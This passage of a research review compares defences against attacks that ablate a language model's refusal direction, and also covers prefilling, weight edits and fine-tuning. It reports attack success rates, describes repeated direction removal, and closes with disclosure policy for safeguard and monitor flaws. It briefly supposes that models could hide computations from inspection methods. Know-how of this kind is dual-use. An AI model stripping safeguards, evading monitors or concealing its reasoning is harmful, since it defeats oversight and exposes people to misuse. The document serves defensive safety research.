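Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a related method called DeepRefusal in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They compute the refusal direction once, on the original model, and then remove it at random during training. Each layer has a 50% chance of being selected, and so does each token within a selected layer, so on average the direction is removed at a quarter of all positions. The model has to learn to refuse even though it can't predict where the direction will be missing. They also start some training answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful content and teach the model to break off and refuse. This prepares it for prefilling, an attack in which the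 attacker writes the opening of the model's reply.

They tested attackers who used the original model's refusal direction separately from attackers who computed a new one on the hardened model. The results for Llama 2 7B show why this matters:

| Training | Original direction removed | New direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 90% | 90% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 16% | 81% |
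| DeepRefusal | 0% | 37% |

Refusal training with harmful openings mostly just moved the refusal direction, so it looks like a strong defence only if the attacker uses the old direction. DeepRefusal held up better. An attacker who recomputed the direction still succeeded more than a third of the time in at least one test, but on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, attacks using either direction succeeded on at most 1.3% of requests.

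On Llama 3, Xie and colleagues also varied the probability of removal while keeping the training examples the same. An attacker using a recomputed direction succeeded 78% of the time with no removal, 74% at a probability of 0.3 and 3% at 0.5. This sudden drop suggests that a developer working on another model might easily choose a setting that doesn't protect it. More removal also made the model more cautious. It wrongly refused 20% of a set of harmless requests with no removal, 28.5% at the chosen setting and 49.5% with removal everywhere.

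In the same experiments, they repeatedly recomputed the direction, as ReFAT does, instead of keeping it fixed. Attackers then succeeded 76% of the time. The recomputed directions were unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. Yu and colleagues had reported a 10% attack success rate for their own version on the same model, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on details of the training.

### Removing the direction repeatedly

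An attacker can recompute the direction more than once. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested attackers who remove a direction, look for whatever signal still separates harmful from harmless requests, and remove that too, for up to eight rounds. They also used an automated tool that tries 200 different edits to the weights, and counted its best result.

Muhamed and colleagues compared several defences on Llama 3 8B. Circuit Breakers and RepBend retrain a model's activations on harmful content so that the model can't easily continue producing it. Both work on internal representations but don't need a refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues' own decoy defence alters a few of the model's components so that harmful requests also produce a strong but irrelevant signal. An attacker who compares harmful with harmless activations then finds and removes the decoy,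 leaving refusal in place.

| Defence | One direction removed | Worst result over eight rounds | Best of 200 edits | Complies with risky-sounding harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | not applicable | 89% | 95% |
| ReFAT | 4% | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1% | 75% | 24% | 96% |
| RepBend | 5% | 58% | 1% | 98% |
| Decoy | 2% | 65% | 18% | 92% |

All of these defences appear to work very well against an attacker who removes one direction, but they fail on more than half of requests when the attacker persists. ReFAT gave almost no protection against the automated tool. The decoy figures come from two versions of the defence, because Muhamed and colleagues used one with more varied decoys for the repeated attack.

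Eight rounds of attack lowered the ReFAT model's score on a test of conversation quality from 7.4 to 4.0 out of 10, while models with RepBend or the decoy defence still scored about 6. ReFAT may therefore be more of an obstacle than its 60% suggests to an attacker who wants a capable model. However, the ReFAT model also refused 40% of harmless requests that sounded risky, which a user would notice. Yu and colleagues found almost no such refusals on a similar test.

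ReFAT's results also vary between models. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, removing one direction worked on 86% of requests to Mistral 7B without ReFAT and 58% with it. For GLM-4 9B, the rates were 87% and 53%.

### Refusal with more than one route

Like attackers, developers can repeatedly find and remove directions, and they can do so during training. Coalson and Hong (2026) built a method around this idea in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. Engineers call a safety device fail-closed if a fault leaves it in the safe state. A gas valve is fail-closed if it shuts when the power goes out and fail-open if it stays open.

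Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, meaning that the model complies when the refusal mechanism fails. In four models, removing just one direction was enough to make the model comply with a large share of harmful requests, even though other researchers have found several directions involved in refusal, which might have provided a backup. Six kinds of jailbreak also weakened the activation along this one direction, by up to 83%.

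A model can have several directions that signal harm and still depend on one of them. Suppose it refuses when its evidence of harm totals at least 4 points. If one direction supplies 4 points and two others supply half a point each, removing the strong one leaves a total of 1, and the model complies. If each of the three supplies 4 points, an attacker has to remove all of them to make the model comply.

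To create such backups, Coalson and Hong train the model in ten rounds. In each round, they search for a direction that switches off refusal in the current model. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests, removing this direction and those from all earlier rounds while it processes them.

Removing the directions one after another can fail when they are not perpendicular. Take an activation of (3, 4, 5) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 4, 5). Then removing (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (−1.92, 1.44, 5), which again has a component along (1, 0, 0). Coalson and Hong instead remove the plane that contains both directions, which leaves (0, 0, 5).

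For harmless requests, they remove nothing and train the model to keep its output close to the original model's. The examples include 200 harmless requests that sound risky. The refusals and most of the other answers come from the model itself, so it doesn't also have to learn another model's style.

### What fail-closed training achieved

Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, handwritten jailbreaks, persuasive rewordings and an attack that scrambles word order. They ran the first three separately against each defended model, so those attacks could adapt to the defence. The table averages the results over the five models.

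| Training | Attack success | Complies with risky-sounding harmless requests | Complies with ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 92% | 98% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 11.1% | 59% | 97% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46% | 95% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 60% | 94% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61% | 94% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 80% | 97% |

Attacks succeed least often against fail-closed training, but its lead over LAT is less than half a percentage point and not statistically significant. It has a clearer advantage in refusing fewer harmless requests. Coalson and Hong report 88.5% compliance, but this figure averages two kinds of harmless request and obscures most of the increase in refusals. Refusals of harmless requests that sound risky rose from 8% to 20%, and on Llama 2 from 28% to 54%. Each model received only 50 of these requests, so the individual figures are rough.

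Other losses in performance were small. Average accuracy on general tests fell from 63.4% to 62.9%, and the conversation score from 6.6 to 6.3. Each training step takes about twice the computation of ordinary fine-tuning, while CAT and LAT take about eleven times as much.

The fail-closed defence also protected a newer model, Granite 4.1 8B, cutting the average attack success rate from 46.0% to 1.9%. DeepRefusal did slightly better, at 0.7%, but its model complied with only 38% of harmless requests that sounded risky, while the fail-closed model complied with all of them. When an attacker tried up to 7,200 randomly altered versions of each harmful request, the fail-closed defence cut the share of requests that succeeded from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 and from 82% to 12% on the smaller Gemma 2.

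Anyone who has a model's weights can prefill its reply, meaning they write the opening themselves. Fail-closed training reduced the average success rate of prefilling across five models from 50% to 22%, but the attack still worked at least 83% of the time on Llama 3 8B. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that prefilling also jailbreaks models with defences against fine-tuning, and that combining it with ablation sometimes works better than either attack alone.

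### Are the routes independent?

The best evidence for independent routes comes from Llama 3 8B. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten training directions at once, the model gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests. They also trained a version with only the newest direction removed in each round, and it gave harmful answers to 97% of requests when all ten were removed. Training the model with all the earlier directions removed together seems to prevent it from relying on them again.

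However, the ten directions from these rounds contributed unequally to refusal. When added to the activations of harmless requests, five of them caused refusals at least a fifth of the time, and three of those did so more than nine times in ten. The last five directions were barely active on harmful requests. Something else must sustain refusal after all ten are removed, and Coalson and Hong suspect that it is some less regular pattern rather than a direction.

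Different directions don't always mean different mechanisms. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Steering a model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. To show that refusal has a backup mechanism, researchers therefore need to remove directions together and observe the model's behaviour, as Coalson and Hong did.

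They also attacked the hardened models with new directions, computed either as the difference between averages or by a stronger method that searches for the direction most effective at switching refusal off. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on average across both methods and four models. The highest success rate was 17%, for the search method on Llama 3.

These tests removed one new direction at a time. Removing all ten training directions is a harsher test, but the model was trained to refuse without exactly those ten. A persistent attacker would look for an eleventh direction in the finished model, then a twelfth. Against ReFAT, this kind of repeated attack raised the success rate from 4% to as much as 60%, so a 2.5% success rate after one removal is weak evidence of how well fail-closed training would withstand it.

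### Changing the words of a refusal

A developer may be able to make refusal less concentrated without removing anything. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests that refusal is concentrated along one direction partly because refusals tend to start with the same words. Training a model to begin its answer with "I", as in "I'm sorry", pushes the last layer's activation towards the output vector for "I". If almost every refusal starts that way, thousands of examples push the activation in much the same direction.

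Labunets measures concentration by stable rank, roughly the number of directions that a set of activation changes occupies. It is the sum of the directions' squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. If three directions have strengths 4, 2 and 2, the stable rank is (16 + 4 + 4) / 16 = 1.5, so one direction dominates. For the first words of refusals, it is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common word, which gives 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if sixteen first words are equally common.

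In the small model OLMo 2 1B, the activation differences that mark refusal had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Training stopped when a copy refused at least 60% of the questions. Using more first words produced a higher stable rank, and removing one recomputed direction then reduced refusals less.

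The result is appealing because rewriting refusals takes very little effort, and developers could do it during a model's original safety training. But a test on 40 chemistry questions and one small model is too narrow to show a complete defence, and Labunets doubts that varied wording would be enough by itself. The attack also removed only one direction, and spreading refusal over more directions should help most against that kind of attack. An attacker who removes several directions might undo much of the benefit, a possibility Labunets left for later testing.

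Fail-closed training could use the finding by varying how its refusals begin. These refusals come from the original model, which probably starts most of them in the same few ways. More varied openings might help later rounds create stronger routes, but they could also cause the problems with unfamiliar wording that Coalson and Hong wanted to avoid.

### Does the protection survive fine-tuning?

No published work shows that a defence trained by any of these methods survives further training. Xie and colleagues, Muhamed and colleagues, and Brugere and colleagues all explicitly exclude fine-tuning. Coalson and Hong tested jailbreaks, prefilling and the removal of directions and individual neurons, but not further training. Labunets used fine-tuning to create the defence and didn't try to undo the defence.

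The closest evidence is discouraging, because in the tampering tests described earlier, fine-tuning still worked on models trained against ablation. Backup routes might slow fine-tuning, but there is no obvious reason they would stop it. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful answers doesn't need to know how many routes there are, because the training can weaken all of them at once.

This matters much less for a company that keeps its weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, because its attackers can only send text, and these defences have their best results against text attacks. For an open-weight release, the protection lasts only until someone trains the model again.

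### How much the insight adds

ReFAT and DeepRefusal both did far better than refusal training on the same examples, but almost any adversarial training might have helped, so this doesn't show that interpretability made the difference. CAT is a tougher comparison because it is adversarial training that doesn't use the refusal direction. Across four text attacks on Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues measured average attack success rates of 16.5% after ordinary refusal training, 9.2% after CAT and 7.8% after ReFAT. CAT therefore achieved about 84% of ReFAT's improvement, though it needed roughly nine times as many passes through the model.

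Fail-closed training outperforms LAT by even less against text attacks. Its advantage in answering harmless requests is larger, but may not come from interpretability. Coalson and Hong trained each model mostly on its own earlier answers, whereas the competing methods used other data, and several of the models representing those methods were existing releases. When Coalson and Hong trained Gemma 2 2B on prewritten answers instead, its compliance with harmless requests fell by about 5.6%.

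Results against removal of the refusal direction are mixed, although one would expect the insight to add more there. Fail-closed training had an average attack success rate of 2.5%, compared with 22.4% for LAT. But CAT reached 5.5%, beating DeepRefusal, which had trained against this very attack and reached about 12%. Some of CAT's success probably comes from excessive caution, which makes a model harder to jailbreak by any method. It complied with fewer than half of the harmless requests that sounded risky.

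Brugere and colleagues made the widest comparison, retraining seven defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, including prefilling and an automated search over weight edits. Their score, which is 1 for a perfect defence, multiplies three quantities: one minus the average harm; the lowest of coherence, directness and compliance with harmless requests; and the share of general knowledge the model kept.

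| Defence | Targets the refusal signal? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Yes | 0.80 |
| Circuit Breakers | No | 0.56 |
| Training against ablation | Yes | 0.56 |
| LAT | No | 0.52 |
| Booster | No | 0.47 |
| No defence | not applicable | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | Yes | 0.39 |
| AMRA | Yes | 0.38 |

Using the refusal direction does not guarantee an effective defence. Two of the four methods that use it scored lower on average than no defence, and ReFAT scored lower than no defence on five of the eight models. AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal, often made the model incoherent.

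INSEP, Brugere and colleagues' own method, makes the direction harder to find in the first place. It measures how well a direction separates harmful from harmless activations as

(difference between the average projections)² / (sum of the two variances)

In the two-dimensional example at the start of the report, the average projections were 7.2 and 2.2 and the variances were 1.96 and 0.04, so the separation is (7.2 − 2.2)² / (1.96 + 0.04) = 12.5. Training lowers this number while preserving the model's refusals and its ordinary answers. An attacker who subtracts one average from the other then gets a direction that has little to do with refusal.

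INSEP's lead suggests that interpretability can help defenders a lot, though the gap probably overstates how much. The other defences ran at their published settings, chosen for other models and attacks. A search for better settings on Qwen 2.5 7B raised Circuit Breakers' score from 0.46 to 0.76, compared with INSEP's 0.86 before any such search. Brugere and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who keeps optimising a new direction against the hardened model. This is a reason for caution because the decoy defence, which also works by spoiling the attacker's estimate, failed on 65% of requests when attackers kept re-estimating.

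For now, the refusal direction seems to help defenders about as much as it helps attackers who search for jailbreak text. Using it saves computation and sometimes improves results, but other methods come close. The exception may be protection against weight edits, where INSEP has a large lead that another group needs to confirm.

### Testing whether a defence lasts

An independent group should train every defence from the same starting models, with the same examples and tuning budget. One version should remove random directions during training instead of the refusal direction. If it does nearly as well, targeting the refusal direction adds little to the benefit of training under disturbance. Another version should use CAT or LAT with the fail-closed training data, to show how much of the difference in refusals of harmless requests is due to the examples.

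Evaluators should then test each finished model against attackers with increasing freedom. Some could remove only the original direction, while others could compute and remove a new one, repeat this until it stops helping, combine it with prefilling, or fine-tune the model. The useful measure is the computation and data an attacker needs to get harmful answers to half the requests while keeping the model working properly. A defence that raises the cost of fine-tuning from $3 to $6 achieves little, even if it blocks every attack that removes a direction.

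The tests also have to be large enough to detect small differences between defences. If attacks truly succeed 1.64% of the time against fail-closed training and 2.08% of the time against LAT, detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 15,000 independent attempts on each. It would be better to use stronger attacks, which leave more room for the defences to differ, and to test models with more than 14 billion parameters, the largest size in these studies.

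Even a thorough test covers only the attacks people know about when they run it. ReFAT looked strong in its designers' tests in 2024, but two years later Muhamed and colleagues got past it with attacks those tests had not included. Developers could release hardened models trained to refuse something innocuous, offer a reward for getting them to answer again, and record how long each model resists attack. If interpretability gives defenders a lasting advantage, models hardened with it should resist for months longer than models trained with CAT or LAT, even against attackers who have read exactly how the defence works.

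## What to publish about safety mechanisms

Researchers can publish all, part or none of what they find about a defence, and attackers can read whatever they publish. The best choice depends on the finding and which models it affects.

### The options

Full publication means releasing the paper, the code and its output. Arditi and colleagues released at least one of the refusal directions they computed, and Cakar and colleagues used it as the target for their searches on Llama 2 7B instead of computing their own.

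A researcher can also describe a method but withhold the tools and the computed directions. Lermen and colleagues took a similar approach to their fine-tuning results in 2023. Readers who want to use the method must recreate what was withheld, so the protection depends on how hard that is.

People who find a security flaw in software commonly tell the developer first and wait for a fix before they publish. This helps only if the developer can fix the flaw and get the fix to users.

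Another option is to share a finding with a limited group, as Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) suggest for some interpretability research in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*. They compare this to keeping smallpox samples in a few highly secure laboratories in case scientists need them, though they admit the comparison is imperfect. But a finding is harder to contain than a virus, because anyone who has heard it can pass it on. The idea behind the refusal direction, for example, fits in one sentence.

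Finally, a researcher can withhold a finding altogether, or decide not to produce it. Complete withholding is hard to observe, but Cakar and colleagues give a partial example. They didn't run their fast search at length on larger models, partly for safety reasons and partly because they lacked the computing power. They acknowledged that attackers might not hold back.

### The argument for withholding

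The argument for withholding a finding about a safeguard needs four premises:

- Attackers could use the finding to do something they can't already do as easily.
- They wouldn't soon discover it themselves.
- Silence costs defenders less than it costs attackers.
- Developers can repair the affected models in the meantime.

Findings about refusal differ greatly in how useful they are to attackers. A refusal direction is very useful for editing an open model but has helped little in searches for jailbreak text. A description of which attention heads carry information about harm is even less directly useful, because someone would still have to develop an attack from it.

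Usability is also hard to judge in advance, because it depends on what other people build. Arditi and colleagues couldn't have known that someone would release software to automate their edit, or how many modified models would follow.

To rediscover a finding, attackers need to have the idea and then carry it out. For refusal directions, the second step is trivial. Wertheizer and colleagues used only 15 harmful requests, each with and without a refusal attached, and report that the choice of requests made little difference. They used the direction to train a defence, which may only need a rough estimate, so an attacker might need more examples. But even several hundred would be easy to collect, and the computing costs under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

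Llama 2's weights had been public for most of a year before anyone described a single direction that controls refusal. Someone else would probably have had the idea within another year or two, because several groups were already working with directions in activation space. Future ideas may be discovered sooner because AI agents can do part of the work. Barez and colleagues describe how an agent could, without human involvement, find an internal direction and test whether the model uses it.

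If the refusal direction had stayed secret, defenders would have lost ReFAT, DeepRefusal, fail-closed training and Derya and Sunar's detector, which all build on it. Adversarial training that doesn't use the direction gave most of the same protection against jailbreak text, so this loss would have been partly offset. Attackers would have lost a convenient edit, but they could have continued to fine-tune. It isn't clear which side would have lost more if this finding had been withheld.

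Keeping attacks secret also leaves people trusting defences that don't work. If Derya and Sunar had kept their attack on JBShield to themselves, other developers might have adopted that detector, and a capable attacker could still have found the same weakness.

The premise about repair determines how long a finding has to stay secret. Suppose that attackers have the same chance, q, of discovering it each month. The chance that they discover it within n months is

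1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table gives the results for three invented values of q:

| Chance of discovery each month | Discovered within 3 months | Discovered within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 38% |
| 10% | 27% | 92% |
| 30% | 66% | over 99% |

Three months might be enough for a company to retrain a probe on its own servers. If so, withholding a finding for that long would prevent most of the harm from it, as long as it is at least moderately hard to discover. Developers can't repair the copies of an open model that people have downloaded, so withholding a finding about an open model only delays the harm unless the finding is very hard to discover.

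Secrecy about a weakness in an open model can still provide a useful delay, but it makes little sense unless the researcher at least tells the people training new versions. If the developer never hears about the weakness, its next open model will probably have it too.

### Four assumptions behind one decision to publish

Cakar and colleagues published a faster attack, along with its code, arguing that disclosing attack methods speeds up defence more than it speeds up exploitation. The weaknesses come from current training methods rather than from their attack, so adversaries could find them independently, and safety researchers need efficient attacks to find them first. They concede that the main risk is that attacks improve before adequate countermeasures are in place. They also list four assumptions their argument depends on.

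Some researchers assume that the need for white-box access limits immediate harm, but they warn against treating it as a lasting safeguard. The assumption has mostly held so far for closed models, since attacks developed on open models rarely work on recent closed ones. Anyone can get white-box access to an open model, but the attack adds little harm because people with the weights can simply remove the model's refusals.

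Cakar and colleagues also assume that the models people can currently exploit aren't yet capable enough to be destructive. This was reasonable for the models they tested, the largest of which had 12 billion parameters and resisted the attack anyway. But the assumption has become hard to defend for open models in general since the paper appeared in July 2026.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports test results that Anthropic published in September for the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Ten attempts would have about a 72% chance of producing at least one exploit if they were independent, but a model that can't exploit a particular flaw may fail however often it tries. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed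 its safety restrictions. Because the vulnerabilities were already known, these results are better evidence of the danger to people who don't update their software than to those who do.

Open models are also catching up. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers think China's adoption of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the United States. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise with a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October.

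Attackers are already using open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen this rise since September. The agency says AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, largely because attackers can combine widely available hacking software with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models. But it also says attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses and gain no new capability from the tools.

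The assumption is therefore out of date for cyberattacks. Research on refusal directions may not have contributed to the rise, since attackers may have removed a model's refusals by fine-tuning, used resold access to a closed model, or worded their requests so that the model had no reason to refuse. Cakar and colleagues could defend the narrower claim that their attack adds little to what people can already do with capable open models.

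Their argument also assumes that laboratories will prioritize robustness once someone shows that a weakness is easy to exploit. Google and Anthropic have built probes into services they control, so they take such attacks seriously, though it isn't clear that published attacks prompted them to do so. Developers of open models have responded less consistently, and Young's comparison suggests that their newer models aren't reliably harder to ablate.

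Websites that distribute modified models can also respond. Stokel-Walker reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The company prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October it took down one that its creator had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks, but left up others with similar descriptions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from distributing such models to everyone. Arditi, whose research led to the technique, said "I honestly feel a bit torn".

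Cakar and colleagues assume that insights from current models will remain relevant to future designs. Bosco and Srinivasan converted a refusal direction from Llama for use in models without attention, which supports this assumption. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, because researchers have developed most interpretability methods on standard transformers. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer has many small networks, sometimes more than 256, and each token goes to only a few of them. Changing a token's activation can change which networks process the token next, so the direct effect of the change is harder to isolate.

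Even if the insights last, they will help future attackers as well as future defenders. Their durability supports publication only if defenders make better use of them, which is the point the argument was meant to prove.

None of the assumptions distinguishes between describing an attack and releasing software that runs it. Developers could test their models with software they received privately. Public release is simpler and reaches testers a private release would have missed, but it also reaches attackers who couldn't have written the software themselves.

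### Advice from interpretability researchers

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the potential harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold some of them. They also want researchers to work with a deployed model's developer to fix a failure before publishing a detailed account of how it happens.

Barez and colleagues also warn against using this advice to argue against open interpretability research. They see the field's dual use as a reason to deploy and evaluate its methods responsibly, not as "a justification for restricting interpretability research itself". They also released code that reproduces key results from the methods they survey, so they evidently don't think that general tools should stay private. The advice and the warning are compatible, since a field can be open even if a few of its findings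 have to wait for a repair. But they give no criteria for deciding when to hold back a borderline finding, so their advice is less helpful in those cases.

Publishing methods for inspecting models could be dangerous even without human attackers, because sufficiently capable models may learn to arrange their computations so that those methods miss something. This danger is speculative, and keeping the methods from everyone would be a large sacrifice to prevent it, but the danger adds some support to Hobbhahn and Chan's suggestion of keeping a few tests in reserve.

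In their 2023 post, Hobbhahn and Chan discuss publication at greater length, but they were worried about speeding up capabilities, not about jailbreaks. They recommend sharing work with high capabilities potential with a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing work with low potential widely.

Some of their reasoning also applies to safeguards. They expect a small number of publications to account for most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without causing harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless. The refusal direction fits this pattern, since few other interpretability findings have led to thousands of modified models.

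The proposal to start with a trusted group may work even better for safeguards than for capabilities. Sharing a capabilities finding with safety researchers while keeping it from capabilities researchers is difficult because they often work for the same companies. This is less of a problem when the finding is a flaw in a company's safeguard, because that company needs to know about it.

Other reasons from that debate apply poorly to safeguards. Casper and Nanda both suggested that work too risky to publish may be better left undone. This is sensible advice for choosing a research topic, but a weakness in a safeguard exists whether or not researchers look for it, and a developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. Mckernon and Shovelain consider detailed research on one specific model relatively safe because it is less likely to apply widely. For safeguards the reverse is closer to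 the truth, because the more precisely a finding describes a deployed model, the more directly someone can use it to attack that model.

### What developers disclose and what the rules let them leave out

Developers already publish a good deal about their own safeguards. Google and Anthropic have described how their probes work and where they fail. Google reported which kinds of disguised request its probe missed most often, and Anthropic reported how many serious weaknesses its red-teamers found.

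Both companies keep the models themselves private, which is broadly in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

The companies chose to publish more technical detail than transparency rules in Europe and California require, and those rules explicitly allow omissions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. *California SB 53* (2025) is a binding state law.

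| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Signatories with the most advanced models | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Public documents | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | A report with each new model; from the larger companies, also a safety framework |
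| Permitted omissions | Details that would undermine safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws |
| Duty to explain omissions | None in the rule on public summaries | Yes, as far as the reason for the omission allows |
| Information for the authorities | A detailed description of safeguards, on request | From the larger companies, regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
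| Records | At least ten years after release | Five years for the unredacted text |

Under either set of rules, a company could probably leave out a probe's weights, its alert threshold, or the details of a flaw that the company hasn't fixed. Californian readers should be able to see that something is missing and roughly why. European readers may not know that anything was left out, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these providers, can ask for a detailed description of the safeguards.

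A company could misuse this freedom by citing public safety to hide how badly a safeguard works. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company has to keep the unredacted text, so an investigator could later check whether its reason for the omission was genuine. A later check wouldn't help people who had already relied on the safeguard.

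A company can usually tell the public how well a safeguard works without telling attackers how to defeat it. Overall success and false-alarm rates give attackers little to act on, so the company can publish them while withholding the text of working attacks, which attackers could copy. A company that withholds the rates too should have to explain why.

Neither set of rules covers university researchers who study other people's models. These researchers and their institutions still decide whether to publish a finding and in what form.

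### Three kinds of finding

A general method, such as comparing average activations to find a direction, should normally be published in full, including code for reproducing the measurements. Attackers can use the method only after further work on a particular model, and someone else will probably think of it before long. Secrecy would also hurt defenders, because general methods improve when many people test them and find out where they fail. Publication does not need to wait for a fix either, because there is no single flaw for a developer to repair.

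The case for publishing doesn't extend to software that removes refusals from any open model, because many more people can use it than could apply the method themselves. Researchers can test a defence against ablation without releasing such a tool. Somebody else may still write one from the published method, as happened with ablation, but that took more than a year.

There is little reason to hide a refusal direction computed for a particular open model. It is a list of a few thousand numbers, and anyone who knows the method can recompute it with little computing power. Volkov's Llama 3 example shows that an ablated version of a popular model can appear within weeks of the original's release. Releasing the direction also lets other researchers check it and compare attacks on the same target.

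An edited model is more dangerous than the direction used to make it, because people can run it without knowing what a refusal direction is. A researcher gains little by uploading an edited model, since colleagues who need one can make their own.

Researchers have more reason to withhold details if the direction was hard to find. Suppose a developer has hardened an open model against ablation and a researcher gets past the defence only after a long search. Publishing the specific edits could save attackers a lot of work. The researcher could instead give the edits privately to the developer and publish only the success rate and the effort involved. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, but it can improve the next version, and users learn that the protection is weaker than they thought.

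The argument for delaying publication is strongest when a researcher finds a flaw in a monitor that a company is using. Once the flaw is published, attackers could exploit it immediately by sending text. Without publication, they may take a long time to find a subtle flaw because they can't compute the monitor's score, as Anthropic's red-teaming suggests. Other defenders lose little by waiting a few months, and the company can replace the monitor on its own servers without asking users to install anything. The researcher should tell the company first and publish after the repair.

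Other companies may have monitors with the same flaw, especially if they copied a published design, so they need a private warning too. Sharing within a limited group makes more sense for a flaw like this than for a general method, because the group has few members and each may have something to repair. Signatories of the EU code already recognise the advantages of sharing ways to evaluate models, although sharing unrepaired flaws would require more trust.

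The company may also ignore the warning. California requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but it doesn't require them to act on what they hear. The public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a flaw that hasn't caused any harm would rarely count as one. The EU code's reporting duties likewise begin with a serious incident, after which the provider has to investigate how its safeguards failed and report this to the AI Office.

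A researcher who finds a flaw in a monitor can press the company to repair it mainly by setting a deadline for publication. If attackers have a 10% chance of discovering the flaw each month, the chance that they know about it rises from 27% after three months to 72% after a year, so the longer the researcher stays silent, the more that silence protects the company's reputation rather than its users. Three months would be a reasonable starting point, with extensions only while the company is working on a repair. If the deadline passes without a repair, the researcher can still publish that the monitor fails, and how often, while leaving out the text that defeats it.
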